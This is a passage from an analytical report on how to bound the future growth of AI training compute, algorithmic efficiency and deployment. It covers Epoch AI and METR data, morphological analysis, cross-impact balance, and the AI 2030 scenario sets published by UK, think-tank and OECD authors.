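# Bounding plausible trajectories for AI compute, algorithmic efficiency and deployment from short records

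## The quantities being bounded and the records behind them

Modern AI systems, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, are trained on large numbers of specialized chips running for weeks or months. AI is growing because companies buy more chips, researchers find methods that need less computing for the same result, and people use the finished systems more. No one can say how fast each of these will keep growing, but it may be possible to bound them by finding values, or combinations of values, that can reasonably be excluded over the next several years. These bounds depend on past measurements, and the records are short. Most of the measurements come from the public databases of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021.

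### What the terms mean

Compute, or computing power, can mean either a total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, roughly additions and multiplications of decimal numbers), or a speed, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). Because chips vary a lot in speed, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used data center chip) that would have the same peak speed.

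Training compute is the number of operations used to produce one model, while inference compute is the number used to run models once they exist. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when a better method reaches the same level with half the compute. Growth in algorithmic efficiency is also called software progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If efficiency has doubled since then, 100 units of training compute count as 200 units of effective compute. Deployment is how much AI people run and use. It can be measured by inference compute, users, revenue, electricity or tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), and these measures may not agree.

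Efficiency can only be defined relative to some measure of capability. One such measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, which tests AI systems independently, describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most of the tasks, METR times paid experts as they work. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, and METR's researchers fit a curve of success probability against task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes a level of difficulty, about what a new hire with no background in the project could do in two hours, and not how long the system can work unattended. The tasks are mostly self-contained jobs in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

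### The accounting that links them

A training run cannot perform more operations than its chips can deliver:

training compute ≤ number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × length of the run

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's compute at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in the number format common in training, and 40% of that is a fair guess for a well-run job. At that rate, the whole fleet would perform about 6 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, twelve times the compute of the largest known training run, Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

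The ceiling is loose because OpenAI also uses its chips for other work. In 2025 it split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving about one billion users, and in 2024 most of the R&D share went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that pattern held, a final run could use less than a quarter of the fleet, which lowers the ceiling to 1.5 × 10^27, three times Grok 4's training compute. This lower figure is less certain than the higher one, because a company can pause other work for a few weeks to free up chips for a final run.

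The factors in this product also determine how fast training compute grows. It can grow through more chips, faster chips, a higher share of peak speed or longer runs, but that share cannot exceed 100% and few developers would wait years for a model. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* takes one year as a soft upper limit on the length of a run. For 19 leading models, it divides training compute by duration to get the hardware's average speed, then multiplies by the seconds in a year to get the compute that hardware could have supplied in a one-year run.

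Effective compute has simpler accounting:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year

Growth rates multiply too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms to estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, a figure it describes as conservative. Efficiency is the least certain of these factors because estimates conflict. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a gain of 2.1 times a year and suggests that much of it may depend on the growth of compute itself, while *From AGI to ASI* also cites an estimate of 6 times a year. With training compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute would rise 12,000-fold over four years under the lower estimate and 810,000-fold under the higher one.

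For deployment, the link runs through the cost of a token:

tokens per second = inference operations per second ÷ operations per token

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts two operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each of the model's stored numbers used to process that token. It adds a term for attention, the step that relates a token to the text before it. This term grows with the length of that text. A model with 30 billion active parameters thus needs 60 billion operations per token before attention. At that count, one H100 running at 40% of its peak could process about 6,700 tokens a second.

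In practice a chip may produce far fewer tokens than its arithmetic speed allows, because it also has to fetch the model from memory. When it writes an answer one token at a time, the fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI calculated the effect for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on racks of 72 Nvidia chips. With requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, memory is the limit until about 870 people share a rack, and arithmetic is the limit beyond that. With 25,000 tokens in, the crossover falls to 130 people. For the newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025, which make up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, the estimate is 20 billion output tokens a second on short requests and 500 million on very long ones. Request length alone accounts for this 40-fold difference, so a token count is a poor guide to compute unless one also knows the model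 and the kind of request.

### Forecasts, scenarios and bounds

A forecast gives a probability or best estimate for an outcome, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. A scenario describes one possible future, such as a river flooding, usually without a probability. A bound is a value or combination of values beyond which one treats an outcome as implausible, and it always rests on stated assumptions. For example, one might say that the water will not rise above a certain line as long as the dam holds. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios as plausible: progress up to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. It gives no probabilities for them and does not imply that they are equally likely.

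An outcome is possible if it breaks no law of physics or arithmetic. It is plausible if one can name a route by which it would come about and nothing known blocks that route. Calling it probable requires an estimate of its odds. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. One training run on all of them for a year could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 400 times the training compute of Grok 4. Such a run is possible but not at all plausible, because every owner would have to give up every other use of the hardware. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a run somewhat larger than Grok 4's is probable a year or so later, though how probable depends on how far one trusts the trend.

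### Why combinations matter

If three factors, such as spending on chips, computing power per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, each grow by a factor of 2 to 4 a year, their product grows by a factor of 8 a year if all three are at the low end and 64 if all three are at the high end. Over four years, the product grows by a factor of between about 4,000 and 17 million. Each factor's range looks fairly narrow on its own, but the joint range is too wide to plan with unless some combinations of extreme values can be ruled out.

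How far the product's range can be narrowed depends on how the factors move together. Suppose each factor's range of 2 to 4 holds 90% of the probability, in a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the factors vary independently, all three exceed their upper ends once in 8,000 cases, and the 90% range of the product shrinks to about 12 to 41 times a year, or 24,000 to 2.9 million over four years. If one investment boom raises all three together, the range is again the full 8 to 64. If growth in one factor limits another, say because money spent on chips is not available for researchers, the range could be much narrower. Keeping the product between 16 and 32 times a year, for example, would give a range of about 66,000 to 1 million over four years.

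Arithmetic sometimes rules out a combination of growth rates. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two leading developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. It would pass 100% during the sixth year, so the two growth rates can't both last that long, though either one could.

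### The records and their latest rates

Training compute has the longest record. The database behind Epoch AI's *AI scaling* holds over 3,700 models going back to 1950, but the published trend starts in 2010 and uses "notable" models, which have a much-cited paper, a record result, historical importance or wide use. A longer record makes the estimate much more precise. Epoch AI found that training compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. The last 27 months of that period alone gave an interval of 1.5 to 11.8.

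Researchers cannot measure algorithmic efficiency directly, so they look for later models that match earlier ones using less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) groups models by capability and tracks those that used less compute than any earlier model in their group, but its sample is too small to show whether the efficiency gains depend on scale.

The time-horizon record begins in 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) re-measured 14 models on 228 tasks. Of these tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, so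 the trend is better established than the level. The method is harder to apply to newer systems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on November 20 that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Deployment records are the shortest. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) could compare only two full years of revenue growth and the start of a third. The table gives the latest published rates. Those of late 2026 come mainly from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* and *Data Insights*.

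| Quantity | What the record measures | Length of record | Latest published growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP per notable or leading model | 14 years in the long fit (2010 to May 2024) | 5× a year for leading language models (Epoch AI, November 5, 2026) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Training compute needed to match an earlier model | About 11 years | 2.1× a year (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) to 6× (cited in *From AGI to ASI*, June 2026) |
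| Time horizon | Human working time of tasks at 50% success | About 7 years (from 2019) | Doubling in 196 days since 2019, or 3.6× a year; in 131 days since 2023, or 6.9× (METR, January 2026) |
| Total AI chip stock | Computing power of all AI chips sold | Under 5 years (from 2022) | 3.3× a year (Epoch AI, January 2026) |
| New AI chips | Computing power sold each quarter | Under 5 years (from 2022) | 2.5× a year since 2024 (Epoch AI, October 29, 2026) |
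| Capacity for agentic inference | Output that the chips could deliver on long, multi-step work | 1 year | 4.6×, against 2.6× for computing power (Epoch AI, November 18, 2026) |
| Tokens | Tokens processed by Google and by all providers | About 1 year | About 10× a year (Epoch AI, May 25, 2026) |
| Revenue | Sales of leading AI companies, without Google's Gemini | About 3 years | 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025, 8× annualized in early 2026 (Todd) |
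| Compute spending | Spending by Anthropic and OpenAI | About 3 years (Anthropic from 2023) | 4× a year for Anthropic, 3× for OpenAI (Epoch AI, November 18, 2026) |

Several of these rates describe "compute" but measure different things, so they can differ by a factor of two without contradicting each other. The total stock of chips has grown faster than quarterly sales now do because it still reflects 2023, when Epoch AI estimates that new capacity grew roughly sixfold. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth rate will fall toward the same figure. Sales growth shows signs of having slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. In a longer series covering only Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI found growth of 2.3 times a year since 2019. Epoch AI also found that the computing power of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since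 August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year, but that record covers barely two years.

Training compute is growing 5-fold a year and the stock of chips 3.3-fold, so each year leading runs must take up a larger share of the world's chips, last longer, or use the chips better. None of these trends can continue indefinitely. The 5-fold figure may be less current than its date suggests, because Epoch AI has had little data on the leading closed models released after early 2025.

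The mismatch is sharper for tokens. Epoch AI projects that the world's capacity to serve a fixed model will grow 3.4-fold a year, while its rough indicators of demand grow about tenfold. Both rates can hold for a while if there is spare capacity or if users move to smaller models, but they cannot both hold for long at a fixed model size and price.

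## Building a consistent set by judging pairs of outcomes

Simple arithmetic shows that token use cannot outgrow the capacity to serve it for long, but most other pairs of AI trends have too little data for such a check. With only four yearly growth rates each for compute and deployment, for example, the correlation between them would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Giving a probability to every combination of outcomes would be harder still, because three factors with three possible outcomes each make 27 combinations, which would take 26 separate estimates. But people who cannot give those probabilities can often still say whether two outcomes could happen together.

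Morphological analysis builds scenario sets from judgements about pairs of outcomes. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky promoted it from the 1940s until his death in 1974. He proposed breaking a problem into factors, listing the forms each factor could take, and examining every combination, including those nobody would have thought of. *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis* (Ritchey, 1998) gives an example in which five forms of energy at each of three stages (source, transmission and storage) make 125 chains. One of them, kinetic to electrical to chemical, describes hydroelectric power stored in a battery.

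Tom Ritchey, who computerised the method at Sweden's defence research agency, has made the fullest case for it. In *General Morphological Analysis*, Ritchey (2002) argues that it suits problems where many factors have no natural unit and more data would not remove the uncertainty. AI growth only partly fits this description. Compute has a unit and a fairly long record, but investors' willingness to keep paying for chips has no obvious unit, and future regulation has no record. Morphological analysis can put all of these in the same table.

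Ritchey also argues that pair judgements make conclusions traceable, and this applies fully to AI. When an expert only announces that some future is implausible, a critic has little to examine. With a table of pair judgements, the critic can find the cell that removed that future, read the recorded reason, and see what changes if that cell changes.

### From factors to a scenario set

Analysts first choose the factors that matter and define a few states for each. The states of a factor should cover every possibility without overlapping, so that any future falls into exactly one. A group of experts then uses a matrix of all pairs of states from different factors to judge whether each pair can coexist. The analysts discard every combination of states that contains an incompatible pair and group the rest into a manageable number of scenarios.

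*Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* (Johansen, 2018) applied these steps to Norwegian defence planning. The factors were the actor, its goal, its method and its means. The remaining combinations fell into six classes, from strategic attack to military operations in peacetime. Johansen included any scenario that might happen under stated assumptions, however improbable. This makes the method suitable for setting bounds, since a bound should also cover unlikely futures.

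The method is practical because pairs are far fewer than combinations when there are many factors. With n factors of k states each:

combinations = k^n

pair judgements = n(n − 1)/2 × k²

| Factors, with three states each | Combinations | Pair judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 27 |
| 5 | 243 | 90 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 405 |
| 15 | 14,348,907 | 945 |

Judging pairs saves no effort with three factors, and a group could just as well discuss the 27 combinations one by one. With ten factors, the group makes 405 judgements about pairs instead of judging 59,049 combinations.

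Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, reports that removing inconsistent pairs typically cuts the number of combinations by 90% or even 99%. Much of this reduction comes from the number of factors, so even a 99% cut is poor evidence that anyone knows much about the future. If experts rule out one cell in nine for every pair of factors, and the exclusions overlap more or less at random, about 70% of the combinations survive with three factors and about 0.5% with ten, although the experts are no more confident about any single pair.

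### Why a pair may be inconsistent

In *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, Ritchey (2015) calls filling in the pair matrix "cross-consistency assessment" and distinguishes three grounds for ruling out a pair.

Two outcomes are logically inconsistent when the meaning of the terms rules out having both. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters, for example, no country could both build only in the largest cities and give everyone the same quality of shelter. Similarly, the leading AI developers' compute can't grow faster than the world's for so long that their share passes 100%. At recent growth rates, both trends can hold for three years but not for eight, so the experts have to agree on the scenario's length before they fill in the matrix.

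An empirical inconsistency depends on what people know about the world. Ritchey's example is a strategy of preventing earthquakes, which nobody can do yet. Most exclusions in an AI scenario set would be empirical, and they can go out of date as technology changes.

A normative inconsistency is a combination that people find unacceptable. Swedish fire chiefs told Ritchey's group that it was possible to give every rescue service specialised equipment, but bad policy to do so without training. A fire service can reject an option for that reason, but a set meant to show what could happen should still include futures that people find unacceptable. Many people would object to AI spreading quickly with very little safety testing, for example, but their objection doesn't make it less likely. Marking that pair as inconsistent would leave out one of the futures that most needs attention and make the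 set's bounds look more reassuring than they should. Ritchey's groups therefore make only logical and empirical judgements at first, and add clearly labelled normative ones later, when the purpose is to choose a strategy.

Experts also differ in how sure they are. Zwicky marked pairs only as possible or impossible. Ritchey adds a middle grade for pairs that are possible but unlikely, and advises against using many more grades because experts' knowledge is rarely precise enough to support them.

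### A worked example with 27 combinations

Take compute, algorithmic efficiency and deployment as the factors, and let each grow slowly, on trend or fast over the next four years. Suppose a group of experts rules out three pairs:

- Slow compute with fast efficiency, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips.
- Fast compute with slow deployment, because companies would stop buying chips at a rising rate if few people paid to use them.
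- Slow efficiency with fast deployment, because a service that hardly gets cheaper is unlikely to spread quickly.

Each exclusion removes three combinations, one for each state of the remaining factor. No combination contains two of the excluded pairs, because one factor would have to be both slow and fast. The three exclusions therefore remove nine combinations and leave 18. Each cell of the table shows the deployment growth that remains possible in that case.

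| | Slow efficiency | Efficiency on trend | Fast efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow compute** | slow, on trend | slow, on trend, fast | none |
| **Compute on trend** | slow, on trend | slow, on trend, fast | slow, on trend, fast |
| **Fast compute** | on trend | on trend, fast | on trend, fast |

Some researchers would dispute that efficiency depends on compute in this way. If the group accepts their view and allows slow compute with fast efficiency, three combinations return, bringing the total to 21. The group can also use Ritchey's middle grade to mark the disputed pair as unlikely, then report the totals with and without it.

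Two thirds of the combinations remain even after all three exclusions. According to Ritchey, most morphological models keep only 1% to 10%, but models of the distant future often keep many more, because few developments can be confidently excluded that far ahead. For AI, the same difficulty seems to arise only a few years ahead.

The all-slow and all-fast combinations also survive. Ritchey notes that when the states run from low to high, the exclusions tend to gather in opposite corners of the matrix, where one factor is high and the other low, and they did so here. If each factor grows 2-fold to 4-fold a year, their product still ranges from 8 to 64, as it did before any pairs were judged. The highest value would be ruled out only if the experts also excluded a pair of fast outcomes, such as fast compute with fast efficiency. The exclusions are still informative, since a planner no longer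 has to prepare for, say, rapidly growing use of AI whose efficiency has stalled.

### Conflicts among three factors

A combination can fail even though each of its pairs is possible. In the example, suppose the computing power for running models grows 2-fold a year under slow compute, 3-fold under on-trend compute and 4-fold under fast compute. Suppose also that slow, on-trend and fast efficiency cut the operations needed per token by factors of 1.5, 3 and 6 a year, which assumes that savings in training carry over to running the models. Under fast deployment, let the number of tokens grow 12-fold a year.

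Fast deployment can coexist with slow compute if efficiency is fast (2 × 6 = 12), and with on-trend efficiency if compute is fast (4 × 3 = 12). Nobody has objected to slow compute with on-trend efficiency. The combination of slow compute, on-trend efficiency and fast deployment therefore stays in the set of 18. But slow compute and on-trend efficiency together supply only 2 × 3 = 6 times as many tokens a year, half of what fast deployment needs.

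If slow deployment means 3-fold growth and on-trend deployment means 9-fold growth, the same check removes six of the 18 combinations. Three of them pair slow efficiency with on-trend deployment, which the experts could have excluded by doing the arithmetic. The other three can be found only by considering all the factors together. Companies could move chips from research to serving users, but raising the share that serves users from half to all over four years would add only 19% a year to capacity, too little to restore any of the six. Where factors have numerical values, it is therefore worth following the pair judgements with a calculation on the whole combination.

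Ritchey also warns of the opposite mistake, in which two factors seem incompatible only because both depend on a third. For example, the reason for excluding fast compute with slow deployment is about revenue. If the group added revenue as a fourth factor, it should judge compute against revenue and revenue against deployment, and drop the direct exclusion. Otherwise it would count the same constraint twice and might rule out possible futures, such as one where investors pay for chips years before customers do.

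### Cross-impact balance

Cross-impact balance, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed in 2001, includes the direction and strength of influences between developments, which morphological analysis leaves out. According to Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, analysts using morphological analysis judge whether developments can coexist, while those using cross-impact balance judge which developments cause which.

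As Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, explains, experts score how much each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). To test a scenario, an analyst adds up the scores:

score of a state = sum of the impacts on it from the chosen states of all the other factors

A scenario is consistent if each factor's chosen state scores at least as high as any other state of that factor.

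Weimer-Jehle's example is a group of five people who influence each other's opinions. Each person agrees with a statement, disagrees or is indifferent, which makes 3^5 = 243 combinations. In one of them, Tom is indifferent, Nancy and Max disagree, and Ray and Helen agree. Tom thinks highly of Helen, so her agreement adds +3 to his score for agreeing and −3 to his score for disagreeing. Max's disagreement adds −2 for agreeing and +2 for disagreeing. Tom's totals are +1 for agreeing, 0 for indifference and −1 for disagreeing. The scenario is inconsistent because it has Tom indifferent when agreeing has the highest total.

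Only two of the 243 combinations pass for all five people. In one, everybody is indifferent, and in the other, Nancy and Max agree while the rest disagree. Tom and Ray share an opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly, so the method can reveal indirect connections that nobody entered. An analyst can start from a failed scenario, change each losing opinion to its highest-scoring alternative, and repeat. From the scenario above, this leads to the second consistent one in five steps, but in other cases it can keep returning to the same scenarios.

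To rescore the AI example, suppose that four influences matter. Compute promotes efficiency, because experiments need chips. Compute and efficiency both promote deployment, by providing capacity and lowering costs. Deployment promotes compute, because sales pay for chips. The scores are illustrative and the same for all four influences:

| State of the influencing factor | Effect on slow growth | Effect on on-trend growth | Effect on fast growth |
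|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| On trend | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Fast | −2 | 0 | +2 |

Each row adds up to zero, as Weimer-Jehle recommends, since anything that promotes one state makes its alternatives less likely.

The pair matrix did not exclude the combination of slow compute, on-trend efficiency and fast deployment. Slow compute gives slow, on-trend and fast deployment scores of +2, 0 and −2, and on-trend efficiency gives them −1, +2 and −1. The totals are +1, +2 and −3. Fast deployment has the lowest total, so the combination fails. Because the method adds up all the influences on a factor, it can detect conflicts that pairwise exclusion misses.

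Just three of the 27 combinations pass: all three factors slow, all on trend, or all fast. This is because, in this scoring, only deployment influences compute, so compute must match deployment, and only compute influences efficiency, so efficiency must match compute.

If efficiency does not depend on compute, the scores for that influence become zero and seven combinations pass, four of them new. One new combination is slow compute with fast efficiency and slow deployment. Another is fast compute with slow efficiency and fast deployment, which contains a pair that the morphological analysis excluded. It passes because plentiful chips offset slow progress in algorithms, so the three deployment states tie.

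The disputed judgement therefore matters much more in cross-impact balance, where changing it raises the number of survivors from three to seven, than in the morphological analysis, where it raised the number from 18 to 21. The scores for the middle state also matter. If on-trend growth in one factor has no effect on the others, there are still three survivors with the influence of compute on efficiency, but nine instead of seven without it.

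Adding up scores can fail when one factor's effect on another depends on a third. Ross and Ross (2026) give an example from Germany's energy transition in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*. Fast permitting helps to build the electricity grid, and it helps more when the public is in favour, so they add an extra point when both conditions hold. But somebody has to think of each of these exceptions, and the number of possible triples grows quickly with the number of factors. With 15 factors, there are 105 pairs and 455 triples.

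### What the surviving scenarios leave out

Few combinations pass the consistency rule, which suits someone who wants a few contrasting scenarios but is a problem for someone who wants to know the limits of what could happen. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021) call the rule highly restrictive in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*. In another of Weimer-Jehle's examples, it keeps three of 324 combinations. Salo and colleagues also construct a small matrix, with two factors of three states each, for which no scenario is consistent, even though one of the nine combinations would have to occur.

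Salo and colleagues are mainly concerned that, in fields such as nuclear waste, analysts want estimates of risk that may be too high but are not too low. If analysts study only the consistent scenarios, they may neglect the danger in the others. Salo and colleagues accept that analysts can correct for this by adding dangerous scenarios, but the method doesn't show whether they have added enough.

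Another reason to keep some inconsistent futures comes from research on social and technological transitions, where Kosow reports an argument that inconsistencies are a sign of change. AI deployment may be going through such a change now, with demand for tokens growing much faster than the capacity to serve them. A rule that required demand and capacity to balance would have excluded the current situation.

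A surviving scenario is also not necessarily likely. Eight of the 18 combinations in the morphological analysis have compute on trend, but that proportion depends on how the experts divided up the possibilities and which pairs they excluded, so it is not the probability that compute stays on trend. If they had split fast growth into fast and very fast, the proportion would have changed without anyone learning anything about compute.

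Salo and colleagues suggest expressing the judgements as limits on probabilities. An expert might say that a pair has at most a 2% chance instead of calling it impossible, and an optimisation program then finds the lowest and highest levels of risk that fit all such statements. In the AI example, if each of the three excluded pairs has a chance of at most 2%, the nine combinations containing them have a combined chance of at most 6%, because no two of the pairs can occur together. If the experts were overconfident and the true limit is 10% for each pair, the combined chance could be as high as 30%. Few planners would ignore a 30% chance of a serious problem, though they might reasonably ignore a 6% chance of a minor one.

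Pairwise exclusion seems safer for setting bounds because it removes a future only if someone is prepared to defend the claim that two of its outcomes can't coexist. Cross-impact balance removes a future if an alternative fits even slightly better, which is useful for picking typical scenarios but too strict for finding the limits.

### Who makes the judgements

These judgments depend on the experts who make them, and experts disagree. Ritchey ran trials in which different groups filled in identical matrices and then met to discuss their differences, but gave no figures for how often they had agreed. Evidence from a related task suggests that the differences can be large. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a study of structured risk estimates, two panels of human experts assessed the same tasks, and their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, with one panel systematically lower.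 One group may well exclude a pair as practically impossible when another considers it only unlikely.

Assembling experts is also slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to try language models instead. Ross and Ross used a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to play five experts in a cross-impact balance study of Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The simulated experts covered policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. Ross and Ross instructed them to argue, avoid agreeing too quickly, and record dissent before settling on an answer. The experts chose 15 factors with three states each, gave 1,890 scores for the influences between them, and rated their confidence in each score.

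Ross and Ross then ran 10,000 simulations, each with random shocks and slightly different scores. The scores varied more where the panel had been less confident. By 2050 the simulations had shifted towards net-zero emissions. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, so a critic can look up the argument behind any score, which most human workshops don't allow.

Ross and Ross present the study as a proof of concept and report no comparison with a human panel. A single model played all five experts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent people. The 10,000 simulations estimate the share with a certain outcome to within about one percentage point, but they can't show whether the scores were right. In *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, a follow-up using the same data, Ross (2026) cautions that such shares are not probabilities of the scenarios,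 and describes the approach as "structured expert judgement stepped through time on a thin cross-impact scaffold".

Direct comparisons between models and people have given mixed results. In *Scalable Delphi*, the estimates of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed by 5.0 points on average from those of one of two human panels, which were 16.6 points apart. The model's estimates must therefore have been at least 11.6 points from the other panel's, and nothing shows which panel was right. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which compared several models with six human experts on security surveys, had less favourable results. The experts' answers varied widely. The models gave different answers when asked again, agreed only moderately with one another, and matched the human answers poorly. The study recommends using models to explore ideas, but not to replace individual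 experts.

Simulated panels may be useful here even if they are used only to explore. A panel can fill in the same matrix hundreds of times at little cost, so an analyst can see which judgements vary and which of those change the set of surviving scenarios. Human experts could then spend their time on the judgements that do both. In the 27-combination example, the obvious candidate is the effect of compute on efficiency.

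## AI scenario sets built by excluding combinations

A British government office, a think tank and an international organisation have each published a set of AI scenarios for 2030. The first two started with every combination of their factors and removed some, while the third concluded that it couldn't rule out any of its scenarios. Many combinations were removed because policymakers didn't need to read about them, not because they couldn't happen. Anyone using the remaining scenarios as bounds has to separate these removals from the ones based on what could happen.

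### From combinations to stories

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) uses five factors: how capable AI systems become, who owns them and can use them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and how well countries cooperate. The Office gave each factor two extreme outcomes, which makes 2^5 = 32 combinations. According to its June 2026 update, *AI Scenarios 2030*, its team tested each outcome against every other and discarded the implausible or incoherent combinations, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

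Those five scenarios sample the plausible futures but don't bound them, since eight other combinations passed the consistency test and then lost the vote. The Government Office for Science also deliberately left out largely favourable futures. Its scenarios assume no new policies from the British government, and most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require some. It had to work fast to have the set ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

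The Government Office for Science's 2026 update scores six factors from 1 to 5, because the Office separated job losses from adoption. That makes 5^6 = 15,625 combinations, but the Office doesn't report a new round of eliminations. It kept many of the old themes, rewrote the stories and changed the scores. It lowered the capability score from 3 to 1 in one scenario, merged two others, and added a fairly favourable one, Augmented Growth, to balance risks and opportunities.

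*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the scenarios of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. Its staff listed 25 possible factors and kept nine that mattered for decisions and depended on each other as little as possible. They turned each factor into a yes-or-no question, giving 2^9 = 512 combinations of answers. They then judged pairs and triplets, discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines, a number they thought readers could manage.

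The storylines became five scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Each has two endings. Comments from a group of 20 outside experts changed some of the scenarios. Arms Race, for example, originally ended in war, but gained a second ending in which the rivalry continues for years without war.

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) instead bases its scenarios on a research review, expert interviews and trend extrapolation, using evidence up to October 2025. It describes four classes of scenario, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and gives two variants of each. The two variants of continued progress, for instance, are "Forgetful AI" and AI that works only in digital settings. The OECD found the evidence insufficient to discount any of the four classes, so its plausible range for 2030 rules out very little, running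 from roughly the abilities of 2025 to systems that broadly surpass people.

All three organisations include both a slowdown and an acceleration in their scenarios. They consulted some of the same people, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD's paper, also contributed to the Centre's scenarios and advised on the British update.

### Where compute and deployment fit in

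None of the Centre's nine factors measures the growth of compute, algorithmic efficiency or deployment. They cover whether the following exist by the end of the scenario:

- AI agents that reliably do common office tasks
- AI that speeds up AI research at least threefold
- safeguards that prevent large-scale misuse
- a method of aligning very capable systems with their developers' goals
- a narrow American lead over China
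- a developer well ahead of all others
- powerful models that anyone can download
- an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments
- a binding international agreement on AI safety

The Centre for Future Generations considered chip supply and the number of AI users but set both aside, treating chip supply as an "upstream" cause of automated research and AI use by a billion people a week as a "downstream" result of other factors. This is a sensible way to avoid counting the same influence twice, but the exclusions therefore can't rule out combinations such as fast compute growth with slow deployment. The Centre worked out its compute figures separately, to fit stories it had already written.

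In the British update, compute and algorithmic efficiency are two of eight components of capability, so fast compute growth with slow efficiency gains could get the same capability score as the reverse. Adoption has its own score. The table shows how the Government Office for Science rates its five scenarios.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
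| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative, so a 1 for capability still means systems much better than those of 2026, and a 1 for adoption is the lowest level that the Office considers plausible by 2030. The Office compares the pace of adoption in Slow Burn to that of electrification in the early twentieth century, and the pace in Augmented Growth to that of smartphones in the 2010s. The scores are also rough. An annex to the update gives Slow Burn a 2 for access instead of a 3.

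Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The Office generally assumes that better systems spread faster because they are more reliable and people trust them more. It accepts that very capable AI could spread slowly if access were limited or if laws, habits and organisations slowed adoption, but none of its five scenarios shows this. A planner who used the set to bound possible futures would therefore exclude one that the Office considers possible.

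### The Centre's exclusions

The Centre for Future Generations publishes four exclusions, with a reason and the coded answers for each, so a critic can check each one. Ritchey valued this traceability in the method, and here it exposes several problems.

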